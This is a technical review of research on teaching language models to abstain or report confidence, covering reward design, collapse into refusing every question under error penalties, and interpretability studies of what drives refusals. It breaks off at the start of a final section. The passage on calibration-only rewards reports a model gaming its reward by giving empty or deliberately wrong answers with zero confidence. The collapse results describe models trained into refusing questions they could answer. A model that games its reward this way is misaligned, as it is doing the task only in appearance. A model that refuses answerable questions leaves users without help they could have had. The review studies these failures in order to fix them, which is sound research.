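Unlike a gate, training can turn wrong answers into right ones. Even a perfect gate on the original Llama model could give correct answers to at most 38.7% of the NaturalQuestions test questions, whereas the model trained with KARL answered 42.7% correctly.

However, that gain does not depend on teaching the model to abstain. Training with the binary reward raised the same model's accuracy to 56.3%, and an operator could add a confidence threshold to that model. A fair comparison would give both methods the same accuracy training.

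A trained model's threshold can't be adjusted after training. With Reinforced Hesitation, changing t requires training a model with a different penalty. A trained model also doesn't show how close a decision was, so an answer with a 51% chance of being right looks the same as one with a 99% chance.

Mohamadi and colleagues tried to restore the control by training one model with a penalty that varied by problem and was stated in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the penalty increased from 0 to 10, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average, performed slightly better. They think training treated the changing penalty partly as noise in the reward, and they consider separate models more reliable for now.

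An operator who keeps several models can use them in sequence. The most cautious model gets the problem first, and whenever a model abstains, the problem goes to one trained with a lower penalty. On the MATH problems, a chain that ended with the penalty-1 model answered 88.5% correctly and 6.9% wrongly. Adding the model trained without a penalty raised these figures to 90.0% and 10.0%. The chain needed fewer than two responses per problem on average. However, the operator can choose among only a few stopping points and has to train and store a model for each one.

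## How trained abstention collapses, and training a confidence report instead

A model trained with an error penalty can end up refusing every question, including those it would almost always answer correctly. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, prove that this can happen even when a rational agent facing the same penalty would follow the threshold rule exactly. It happens because training proceeds in many small steps that each follow the local slope of the reward. Their remedy is to train the model to report its confidence with every answer, and to apply a threshold only when the model is in use.

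### How the training signal vanishes

Che and colleagues treat the choice between answering and abstaining as binary. For each question, the model computes a number v and answers with probability σ(v), where σ is the S-shaped function that probes use. At v = 2 the model answers 88% of the time, and at v = −5 less than 1%.

If the answer is correct with probability p, answering earns m = p − (1 − p)L on average and abstaining earns 0. The average reward is therefore σ(v) × m, and a training step changes v in proportion to the slope of this reward:

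σ′(v) × m, where σ′(v) = σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)).

The factor σ′(v) measures how much the probability of answering responds to a small change in v. It is largest when the model answers half the time, and it approaches zero when the model almost always answers or almost always abstains.

Developers usually add a penalty that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. If v₀ is the original value of v and β is the strength of the penalty, the total push on v is

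σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The pull back weakens as v falls far below v₀. It scales with the distance between them, but σ′(v) multiplies it too, and σ′(v) shrinks much faster than the distance grows. The table shows this for L = 4.5, β = 0.01, v₀ = 2 and a question with p = 0.9, where both forces favour answering.

| v | Probability of answering | Push from the reward | Pull towards the original model |
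|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.047 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.113 | 0.005 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.003 | 0.0005 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.00002 | 0.000005 |

At v = −10 the reward still favours answering, but its push is over 2,000 times weaker than at the start.

Other questions drive v down in the first place. Suppose that 80% of the training questions have p = 0.25 and the other 20% have p = 0.95. With L = 4.5, answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average, while answering an easy one gains 0.7. A model that answers everything loses about 2.4 points per question. If training moves v for all the questions together, the losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones, and v falls for the easy ones as well.

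In this simplified case, once answers are rare, the answer rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to training time. The average reward is about −2.4 times the answer rate, so it rises towards zero, which looks like steady improvement on a chart of training reward. The chart does not show that the model is moving away from a better policy, answering only the easy questions, which would earn about +0.15 per question. Che and colleagues prove a similar law for a more complex model, up to logarithmic factors and for a limited period, under conditions that they check on each run.

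A KL penalty of ordinary strength doesn't prevent total refusal either. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, the divergence at total refusal is only ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β, so the penalty is at most about 0.1 points per question, far less than the model gains by not answering. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would make the penalty for total refusal infinite and keep the answer rate above a minimum roughly proportional to β, but standard training does not do this.

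### Three conditions for collapse

The proof requires three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents the collapse in the cases that Che and colleagues analyse:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that the average p is below the threshold t.
- The questions share a bounded readout. The model converts its evidence about each question into v by a common rule, and the evidence can change v by only a limited amount.
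- Abstention is an action that the model can take during training.

If each question had its own v instead of a shared readout, training would settle each v at v₀ + m/β. With the values in the table, v would be 47 for the question with p = 0.9, so the model would always answer it. For a question with p = 0.25, v would be about −310, so the model would always decline. The model would then follow the threshold rule almost exactly.

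Many models may meet the condition on average accuracy. AA-Omniscience, a public leaderboard of factual questions, awards a point for a correct answer and deducts one for an error. At its launch, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. Che and colleagues infer that training that penalizes errors on such questions would initially push most of these models towards refusal. This inference depends on each model declining to answer whenever its confidence falls below a sharp threshold, which the leaderboard does not test.

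The collapse can reverse. As training continues, v depends more and more on the evidence about each question, and the easy questions eventually raise the answer rate again. But with a bounded readout, the recovery time grows exponentially with the size of the change the model needs.

Che and colleagues also extend the theorem from a single switch to whole written replies, but only if answers and refusals have separate parameters and the switch has an adjustable term shared by all questions. They acknowledge that an ordinary Transformer, the design behind most current language models, meets neither condition, because it writes answers and refusals with the same parameters and has no such term. The evidence about real models therefore has to come from experiments.

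### When group comparisons cancel the penalty

Terven and colleagues point out that when training compares responses within a group, as GRPO does, the penalty drops out of the training signal if no response in the group abstains. On their scale, a correct answer scores 1 − t and an error scores −t. Suppose the model answers the Tartu question four times and is right once. At t = 0.65, the rewards are 0.35 for the correct answer and −0.65 for each error, with an average of −0.4. At t = 0.85, they are 0.15 and −0.85, with an average of −0.6. After subtracting the average, the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each error has −0.25 in both cases. Raising t makes no difference until at least one response abstains.

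Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with a threshold stated in each prompt. Raising that threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage on TriviaQA by only 2.0 percentage points when the training reward had followed the stated threshold, and by 2.2 points when the reward had used a fixed threshold of 0.75. They do not claim that cancellation caused the weak response, and results varied considerably among their three training runs.

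Che and colleagues describe a different cancellation, which occurs when nearly every response in a group is an abstention. It comes from dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as GRPO often does. The table shows a group with seven abstentions and one answer.

| The one answer | Reward | Group average | Reward minus average | Standard deviation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
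| Correct | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, L = 1 | −1 | −0.125 | −0.875 | 0.331 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, L = 4.5 | −4.5 | −0.563 | −3.938 | 1.488 | −2.65 |

A larger penalty increases the standard deviation by the same factor as the deviation from the average, so the answer's advantage is always √7 or −√7. On average, the advantage of answering is

√7 × [p − (1 − p)] = √7 × (2p − 1),

which is positive whenever p is above 0.5. A developer who chose L = 4.5 to obtain a threshold of 0.82 gets a threshold of 0.5 instead. Each advantage keeps its sign, but an error that should lose 4.5 points has the same weight as one that should lose 1.

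The penalty matters again once groups typically contain several answers. For a group of G responses, this change happens when the model answers about one time in G. For questions with p between 0.5 and 0.82, training therefore encourages answers while they are rare and discourages them once they are common, so the answer rate can settle at a level that depends on the group size.

Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the intended threshold. In the example, the average advantage of an answer is then 0.875p − 3.938(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.82. This doesn't prevent the collapse, however, because σ′(v) still multiplies the whole signal.

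Discarding uninformative groups doesn't prevent collapse either. If a model answers 0.1% of the time, 99.2% of its groups of eight responses contain only abstentions, and every advantage in those groups is zero. Some training methods skip these groups and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the reward's average contribution to the model's updates per response generated. Each update is larger but needs proportionally more responses.

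### Collapse in language models

To test the theory, Che and colleagues first trained a small switch on top of a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. When the model rarely answered and training divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, the push on the switch was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 lowered the answer rate at which the penalty began to matter by a factor of 3.8, close to the predicted 4.

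They then trained all the parameters of the 1.5B model in three runs with different random seeds, and all the parameters of a 7B model in one run. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of short factual questions. Of the training questions, 80% were ones the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and the other 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. The threshold was 0.82. Each reply had to begin with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly. They did not divide by the standard deviation, which rules out the second form of cancellation as the cause.

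The table gives the median probability that the model answered separate questions it could nearly always get right. The control runs differed only in having no reward signal from the hard training questions.

| Model and training | Runs | Start | After 10 steps | After 8,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, full penalty | 3 | 1.00 | 0.004 to 0.008 | Below 0.00002 |
| 1.5B, control | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
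| 7B, full penalty | 1 | 0.56 | Close to 0 | 1.00 |
| 7B, control | 1 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The 1.5B model could still answer correctly. When the researchers forced it to answer the same questions, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training. At the end, the reward slope was zero and the KL penalty slope was below 0.0000000002, while the reward slope in a control run was 108. The controls show that the training signal from the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones.

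The 7B model's probability of answering stayed near zero for roughly 6,000 steps and recovered some time after step 6,300. The recovery was incomplete, because the average was only 0.65 even though the median had returned to 1. A single run is not enough to tell how often or how soon such a recovery happens.

Errors in automatic grading do not explain the result. The researchers checked 3,600 graded answers by hand and found that the grader had rejected many correct ones, especially on the hard questions. With these errors corrected, average accuracy on the training mixture was about 46%, still far below the threshold.

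The experiments show that an ordinary Transformer can collapse, but the researchers built the training mixture to meet the first condition and forced the decision into a single opening symbol. They did not test refusals written freely, perhaps after some reasoning, or models outside the Qwen2.5 family. Wei and colleagues and Pan and colleagues trained models with a penalty of 1, and those models did not end up refusing every question. Che and colleagues suggest that answering may have gained points on average in those training sets. That explanation is less convincing for the Llama model that Wei and colleagues tested without documents. Its accuracy after binary training was only 37%, yet it still answered about half of the test questions. If its accuracy in training was similarly low, answering everything would have lost points during training too, and something else must have prevented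 the collapse.

Total refusal also does not prove that this mechanism is at work. The small Granite model that Jha and colleagues trained may have declined every question because its accuracy was below the threshold. A developer can distinguish the two cases by forcing the model to answer, as Che and colleagues did, and checking whether it still gets some identifiable group of questions right.

### Rewarding a confidence report

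The proposed repair removes abstention from training. The model must answer every question and give a confidence report c, a probability between 0 and 1 that its answer is correct. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the report earns

1 − (Y − c)².

This is the Brier score, reversed so that higher is better. A model that answers 1876 to the Tartu question and reports a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.99 if the year is right and 0.19 if it is wrong.

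The best report is the true probability. With probability p the answer is correct and the report loses (1 − c)², and otherwise it loses c². The average score is

1 − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when c = p. If p is 0.7, a report of 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, while reports of 0.5 and 1 score 0.75 and 0.70. A scoring rule is proper if, as here, reporting the true probability gives the highest average score, and strictly proper if every other report scores lower.

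Rewarding the model only on its Brier score would give it a reason to answer badly. An honest report on an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 points on average, but a deliberately wrong answer with a report of 0 earns a full point. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when they rewarded a 7B model only for calibration. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero even though its calibration was perfect.

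They therefore add a point for a correct answer. With an honest report, the average reward becomes

p + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p²,

which always rises with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report its true probability. Damani and colleagues call this method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Che and colleagues recommend a weight above 1 for the correctness point, because 1 + p² is flat at p = 0 and a model that never gets a question right would have no immediate incentive to improve.

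The logarithmic score is also proper, but it doesn't work this way. It gives ln c for a correct answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. With the correctness point added, an honest answer at p = 0.3 earns −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a report of 0 earns 0. Damani and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which a model had to predict the next draw from five options with unknown probabilities. With the logarithmic score, the model gave an invalid answer almost every time and its accuracy was zero, compared with 34% with the Brier score. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse but was slightly less accurate than the Brier version.

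### Moving the threshold to deployment

An operator can use the model's trained confidence reports as the score for an external gate. The operator can still adjust the gate's threshold because the training reward doesn't depend on it.

The confidence report also avoids the vanishing factor. The slope of the average score with respect to c is 2(p − c). If the model reports 0 for an answer with p = 0.9, the slope is 1.8, which pushes the report strongly upward. Every question produces an answer that the software can grade, so abstention never cuts off the signal. A report written as text brings back a factor like σ′(v), because the model samples the number from a set of possible words. Che and colleagues expect this to do little harm because language models usually start out overconfident, well away from a report of 0.

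They also show that a proper score alone is not sufficient. In a simulation, they gave every report below the threshold the same score, which removed the training signal there. Truthful reports were still among the best-scoring, but the learned confidence drifted to 0.7499, just below the threshold of 0.75, and stayed there.

Another simulation compared trained abstention with a confidence report. Half the questions had p = 0.9 and half had p = 0.2, and L was 4.5. The simulation varied the quality of the model's evidence about which questions were easy.

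| Evidence | Best coverage | Coverage with trained abstention | Coverage with a confidence report and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Medium | 25.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Strong | 46.9% | 0% | 44.2% |

The comparison is not perfectly even because the two methods penalized moving away from the original model differently. When Che and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with one on changes to the parameters, trained abstention reached 23.4% coverage with medium evidence and 46.8% with strong evidence, but the model still answered nothing when the evidence was weak.

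### Results with confidence reports

Che and colleagues also trained the confidence report on the same question mixture as their collapse experiments. In three runs of the 1.5B model, coverage at a threshold of 0.82 rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, accuracy rose from 43% to about 69%, and the ordinary Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run of the 7B model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. In these runs, a small added layer calculated the report from the model's activations after the model had read the question, so the results apply to a prediction of success, similar to P(IK), and not to confidence the model states in words.

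Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence. The model reasons about a question, answers it, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and gives its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with accompanying paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary information. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering factual questions, mathematics, science and common sense.

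Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The first three rows use the same model with different confidence scores.

| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
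| Binary reward, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Binary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward for abstaining, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Confidence report | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After training with the binary reward, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training the confidence report made it useful and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. Token probabilities ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better than the report did, so an operator who only wanted to release a fixed share of those answers would gain nothing from the report. On the other datasets, the report ranked answers better than token probabilities did.

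The row for abstention is little evidence of how well that model abstains, because Damani and colleagues told it never to abstain during the test so that they could compare its confidence. They had trained it with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining. They also evaluated only the confidence scores themselves, not the coverage and selective risk of a gate that uses them.

The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the model trained with the binary reward to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with confidence reports had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis, and its replies were then less than half as long.

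Training the answers and the reports together also helped. When Damani and colleagues started from the model trained with the binary reward and applied the Brier score only to the analysis and confidence, calibration error fell to 0.08, but AUROC was just 0.53, so the reports ranked answers poorly and would be of little use to a gate.

The benefits varied between models and subjects. On HotpotQA, training the report raised AUROC only from 0.51 to 0.58 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Qwen3-8B. When the researchers trained the original Qwen model on mathematics, the report had an AUROC of 0.67 there, compared with 0.78 for a separate classifier. A version that first learned from 500 written analyses matched the classifier, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Much of that loss occurred because the model put unrelated numbers in the answer field, and adding one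 line of instructions raised accuracy to 49.8%.

Calibration also remained poor on unfamiliar questions, with an average gap of 0.21, which is enough to put many answers on the wrong side of a stated threshold. When the model answered the same unfamiliar question several times, its confidence in the different answers often added up to more than 1, as if it had reported 0.7 for 1876 and 0.6 for 1877. As with other scores, logistic calibration on graded questions from the new source could correct general overconfidence.

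## What a model draws on when it declines

Trained confidence reports can work well on familiar questions and poorly on new ones, so it is unclear what the training teaches. The model may learn to detect when it is likely to be wrong, or only which kinds of question it usually gets wrong. It is similarly unclear why a model says "I don't know". It might decline the Tartu question because it has no reliable memory of the date, or because questions about small cities and old railways resemble those for which training rewarded a refusal.

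### Three explanations and a test to separate them

The simplest explanation is that the model has learned to associate certain types of questions with refusal. Fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels could create this association. If most of the relabelled questions contain rare names, the model can fit the labels by declining whenever a question contains a rare name. A familiar type of trick question could trigger refusals in the same way.

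Alternatively, the model may draw on an internal signal of its own uncertainty. Some part of its activations would then vary with its chance of being right and influence whether it declines. Two models with different knowledge could therefore differ in whether they decline the same question.

A more demanding explanation is that the model represents itself as a system with limits. It would use general information about what it can and can't do to decline a question, hand over a task or describe its abilities. It could also take account of faults that don't lower its confidence.

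To separate the three, researchers could make the railway familiar to the model without supplying the answer, by training it on passages about the line's builders, stations and route that omit the year. If the model makes the error of confusing opening dates with construction dates with full confidence, they could also tell it that it often does this. As a control, they would tell it that a different model has this fault, which should have no effect.

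| Explanation | After learning about the railway, but not the year | After learning that it confuses the two kinds of date |
|---|---|---|
| Link from question type to refusal | Starts answering, because the name is now familiar | No change |
| Readout of its own uncertainty | Keeps declining | No change, because its confidence stays high |
| Representation of itself | Keeps declining | Declines more questions about opening dates |

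Existing experiments cover parts of this test.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for activity inside language models that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They mainly studied two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

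The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. For example, one feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while another responded to the correct versions.

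The features also affected refusals. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. Effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were about twice the size of the model's normal activations, so they show what the features can do more clearly than how much they do in ordinary use.

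Part of the mechanism involves attention, the process by which a model moves information between words. In Gemma 2 2B, certain components retrieve facts about a name and carry them to the point where the answer begins. The unknown-name feature made these components attend less to the name, and the known-name feature made them attend more. The researchers found that both features existed before the model was trained as a chatbot, so later training probably attached refusals to an existing mechanism.

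A few months later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. A circuit that produces "I don't know" is active by default, and features for known names switch it off. The researchers suggest that hallucinations often occur when these features switch the circuit off when they shouldn't. A model could then recognize the Tartu railway and give an opening date for it without knowing the date.

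Whether a model recognizes a name depends on what that model has learned, not just on the wording of the question. But a model can recognize the subject of a question without knowing the answer. Ferrando and colleagues defined known and unknown names in a way that makes recognition hard to separate from knowing the answer, because the model could answer questions about every known name and about none of the unknown ones. They excluded cases where the model knows a name but not the requested fact.

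In a separate experiment on a different Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that comes closer to representing uncertainty about the answer. Its activity just before an answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature also responds to news reports in which the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so it seems to represent missing information in general, not specifically the model's own ignorance. Ferrando and colleagues caution that recognizing known names does not imply other forms of self-knowledge.

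Follow-up work has not settled the matter. *HalluSAE* (2026) links individual features to types of error such as confused entities and shifted numbers, but it was designed to detect hallucinations, not to explain refusals. An informal post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, describes adding features for Michael Jordan to the made-up name "Michael Batkin". Basketball became the model's top prediction for Batkin's sport, but its probability rose only from 3.4% to 12.5%.

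### Measuring confidence before offering abstention

The most direct study of whether confidence drives refusals is Google DeepMind's *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B in four phases. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, one correct.

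In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options, and the researchers took the probability of the chosen option as the confidence score. They used a separate set of 1,000 questions to correct the scores for overconfidence. In another prompt, each model saw its own answer and rated it on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Neither prompt gave the option to abstain, so a decision to decline could not have influenced either measure.

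In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Every question had a correct answer, but the prompt said that some might not and instructed the models to abstain if no option was clearly correct. The researchers then checked whether confidence from the first phase predicted abstention in the second.

For Gemma, the fitted rule was

Pr(abstain) = σ(2.69 − 5.57C − 0.84D),

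where σ is the S-shaped function used earlier, C is the confidence score from 0 to 1, and D is the share of 20 attempts in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly. A larger D means an easier question, and the average is 0.66. For a question of average difficulty, Gemma abstains half the time at a confidence of about 38%. The paper gives this implicit threshold as 38.6% in its chart and 38.4% in its text.

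| Model | Correct without abstention | Abstained when allowed | Correct among answers given | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 67.5% |

The fourth column is calculated from the reported shares of correct and wrong replies. For Gemma and Qwen, the paper gives slightly higher figures that don't match those shares. The threshold for GPT-4o is also uncertain, because the published coefficients for confidence alone imply a value of about 56%.

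Gemma's abstention rate falls gradually as confidence rises, with no sharp cutoff at these thresholds. According to the fitted rule, it abstains on 61% of average questions at 30% confidence, 34% at 50% confidence and 15% at 70% confidence. Any abstention curve that falls through 50% has such a threshold, so finding one does not show that the model compares its confidence with a stored number.

Confidence predicted abstention better than the alternatives did. For GPT-4o, its pseudo-R² was 0.106, on a scale where 0 means that a predictor adds nothing and values near 1 mean almost perfect prediction. Question difficulty scored 0.019, features of the wording and topic 0.017, and how easily a search found relevant text 0.005. This is evidence against a simple link between question type and refusal. But the wording and topic measure kept only 23% of the variation in a standard numerical summary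 of the questions, and none of the measures directly recorded how rare a name was. Confidence also left most of the variation in abstention unexplained.

The models responded to their confidence when abstaining, but they were not very good at choosing which questions to decline. Gemma abstained on more than a quarter of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 2 percentage points higher than its original accuracy. The first-phase confidence scores ranked right answers above wrong ones only moderately well, with AUROCs from 0.63 for Gemma to 0.75 for GPT-4o, so a model could rely on them and still decline the wrong questions.

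### Changing the model's confidence

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention by changing Gemma's activations while keeping the question the same. Correlation alone could not show this, because confidence and abstention could both depend on something else in the question.

The researchers began with 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining, and 25 on which the preference was weak. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups did not differ in accuracy. The researchers subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first to get a direction for high confidence. They then added or subtracted this direction while Gemma answered 500 other questions. At full strength, the change was 6% of the size of the normal activations, far smaller than in the experiments on known names.

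Without intervention, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest intervention towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. These figures are averages over interventions at eleven of the model's layers. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% as the intervention moved from low to high confidence, because Gemma attempted many more questions.

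The question and the model's stored knowledge stayed the same, so the wording alone cannot explain the change. Kumaran and colleagues built the added direction from the gap between the best answer and the abstention option, so it may partly represent an inclination to refuse instead of uncertainty about the answer. A direction built from first-phase activations, before the model could abstain, would be a cleaner test. The researchers chose the second phase to change the activations in the setting where the model uses them.

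A further analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the other options, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure provides little independent evidence. Gemma always gave the most probable reply, so it abstained exactly when "5", the option to abstain, was more probable than any other option. A shift in probability away from "5" is therefore almost the same thing as a lower abstention rate.

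### Changing the threshold

The fourth phase changed the instructions instead of the activations. The prompt told each model to judge privately how likely its answer was to be correct, answer if that likelihood was above a stated threshold, and otherwise choose "5" to consult an all-knowing model. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps.

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their first-phase confidence still helped predict which questions they declined. For GPT-4o, predicting abstention from both threshold and confidence, rather than threshold alone, raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24. But the model was much too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at every threshold below 80%, yet it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%.

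The models also weighted their confidence differently. Ideally, a 1-point rise in confidence would offset a 1-point rise in the threshold. It offset 1.80 points for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. These differences could reflect different training, but the study does not test this.

Gemma's response to the threshold depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma could connect its confidence with abstention, but it did not do so with every prompt that asked it to.

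### A second confidence signal

The confidence rating that each model gave its own answer in the first phase predicted correctness poorly, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60. Yet it helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the analysis accounted for the probability of the chosen option. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that abstention depends on more than the strength of the evidence for each answer. They propose that models draw on a richer internal signal, and that the rating and the probability each capture part of it.

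Probes trained on Gemma's activations from just before its first-phase answer explained 58% of the variation in the corrected probabilities and 39% of the variation in the ratings. Adding either confidence measure to the activations barely improved predictions of the other, so the activations already contained most of the relevant information.

The same activations predicted later abstention much better than the two measures did, even though the model had not yet been given an option to abstain. The remaining signal had an AUROC of 0.77, which fell only to 0.75 after the researchers controlled for difficulty, wording, search results and the full set of answer probabilities. They do not know whether it represents a further component of uncertainty or something unrelated to the chance of being right, such as a general tendency to be cautious on certain topics. A separate probe for correctness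 found no additional information that predicted abstention, which makes it unlikely that the activations held hidden information about which answers were wrong.

### Own ability or general difficulty

A model could also learn which questions are hard for language models in general, without learning anything specific to itself. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to choose between solving and delegating problems in mathematics or science. They then tested the models on 722 Python programming problems. Before the training, both models had chosen to attempt every programming problem, although a single attempt succeeded only 56% or 68% of the time, depending on the model.

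The researchers measured how often each Qwen model and an unrelated model, OLMoE, solved each problem in 32 attempts. A Qwen model's decisions had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with its own success when the researchers controlled for OLMoE's success, but only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's success when they controlled for the Qwen model's own. The decisions also scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher on macro-F1 than a rule that delegated the same number of problems, choosing those OLMoE solved least often.

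The researchers also checked whether the models had only learned to recognize which test a problem came from. The mathematics questions came from three tests of very different difficulty, so a model could score well by attempting everything from the easy test and delegating everything from the hard one. They shuffled the decisions within each test, which preserved this advantage but removed the link between decisions and individual problems. In all six models, the real decisions scored 3.4 to 9.6 percentage points higher than the shuffled ones.

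The decisions therefore contain information about the particular model and problem. But training rewarded each model for predicting its own successes and failures, so it may have learned that it usually fails at problems with certain features, without using any internal sign of uncertainty. Training a different model on the same record of successes and failures would be a useful control. If that model predicted the results equally well, the comparison would not show that the original benefits from access to its own activations.

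### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence supports a limited version of the second explanation, that internal signals related to uncertainty influence refusals. The DeepMind experiments provide the strongest support, because changing the activations changed the decision on the same questions. Learned links may still account for part of the behaviour, especially where a model mainly recognizes a name.

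A model could produce all of these results without representing itself as a system with limits. The DeepMind study used short factual questions with fixed options, and Yang and colleagues tested a choice that they had specifically trained the model to make. That choice transferred from mathematics to programming, so it is fairly general, but a readout of uncertainty could transfer in the same way. The case for self-representation would be stronger if the same internal representation affected refusals, delegation and the model's descriptions of its abilities, and distinguished the model's own faults from those of another model.

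An external gate needs only a score that separates right answers from wrong ones on the questions it will receive, so the model need not have any of these three mechanisms. P(True) relies on the model to judge its own answer, but the operator can check the resulting score against graded answers without knowing how the model produces it. Even a score based on rare names could work until the questions changed.

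### Self-monitoring and theories of consciousness

Some researchers on AI consciousness are interested in these mechanisms because certain theories connect consciousness with monitoring one's own mental states. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) lists possible indicators of consciousness drawn from several scientific theories. One indicator, monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptions from noise, comes from higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system in some way represents itself as being in that state. A model that used an estimate of its own reliability to decide whether to answer would have something similar, though it would monitor answers instead of perceptions. Others argue that a system can detect its own errors without experiencing anything, as an error-checking program does, and some critics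 hold that consciousness also requires a living body or a particular physical structure. Kumaran and colleagues describe their results as consistent with a separate process that evaluates the model's answers, but say the results do not establish that one exists.

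## The two routes compared at equal coverage

An external gate and a model trained to abstain usually answer different shares of the questions, so their overall scores may only show which is more cautious. In the earlier example from Zhang and colleagues, one model answers 5% of 10,000 questions and gets 495 right and 5 wrong, while the other answers 80% and gets 7,200 right and 800 wrong. These results don't show which model is better at choosing which questions to decline.

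Any score that covers all the questions assigns a value to abstention. Accuracy counts an abstention as an error. The wrong-answer rate over all questions counts it the same as a correct answer, so a model can improve that score by declining questions at random. Accuracy minus this rate, the main score that Wei and colleagues report for TruthRL, puts an abstention halfway between the two. Selective risk leaves abstentions out, but it does not show how many questions went unanswered.

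### Separating better answers from better abstention

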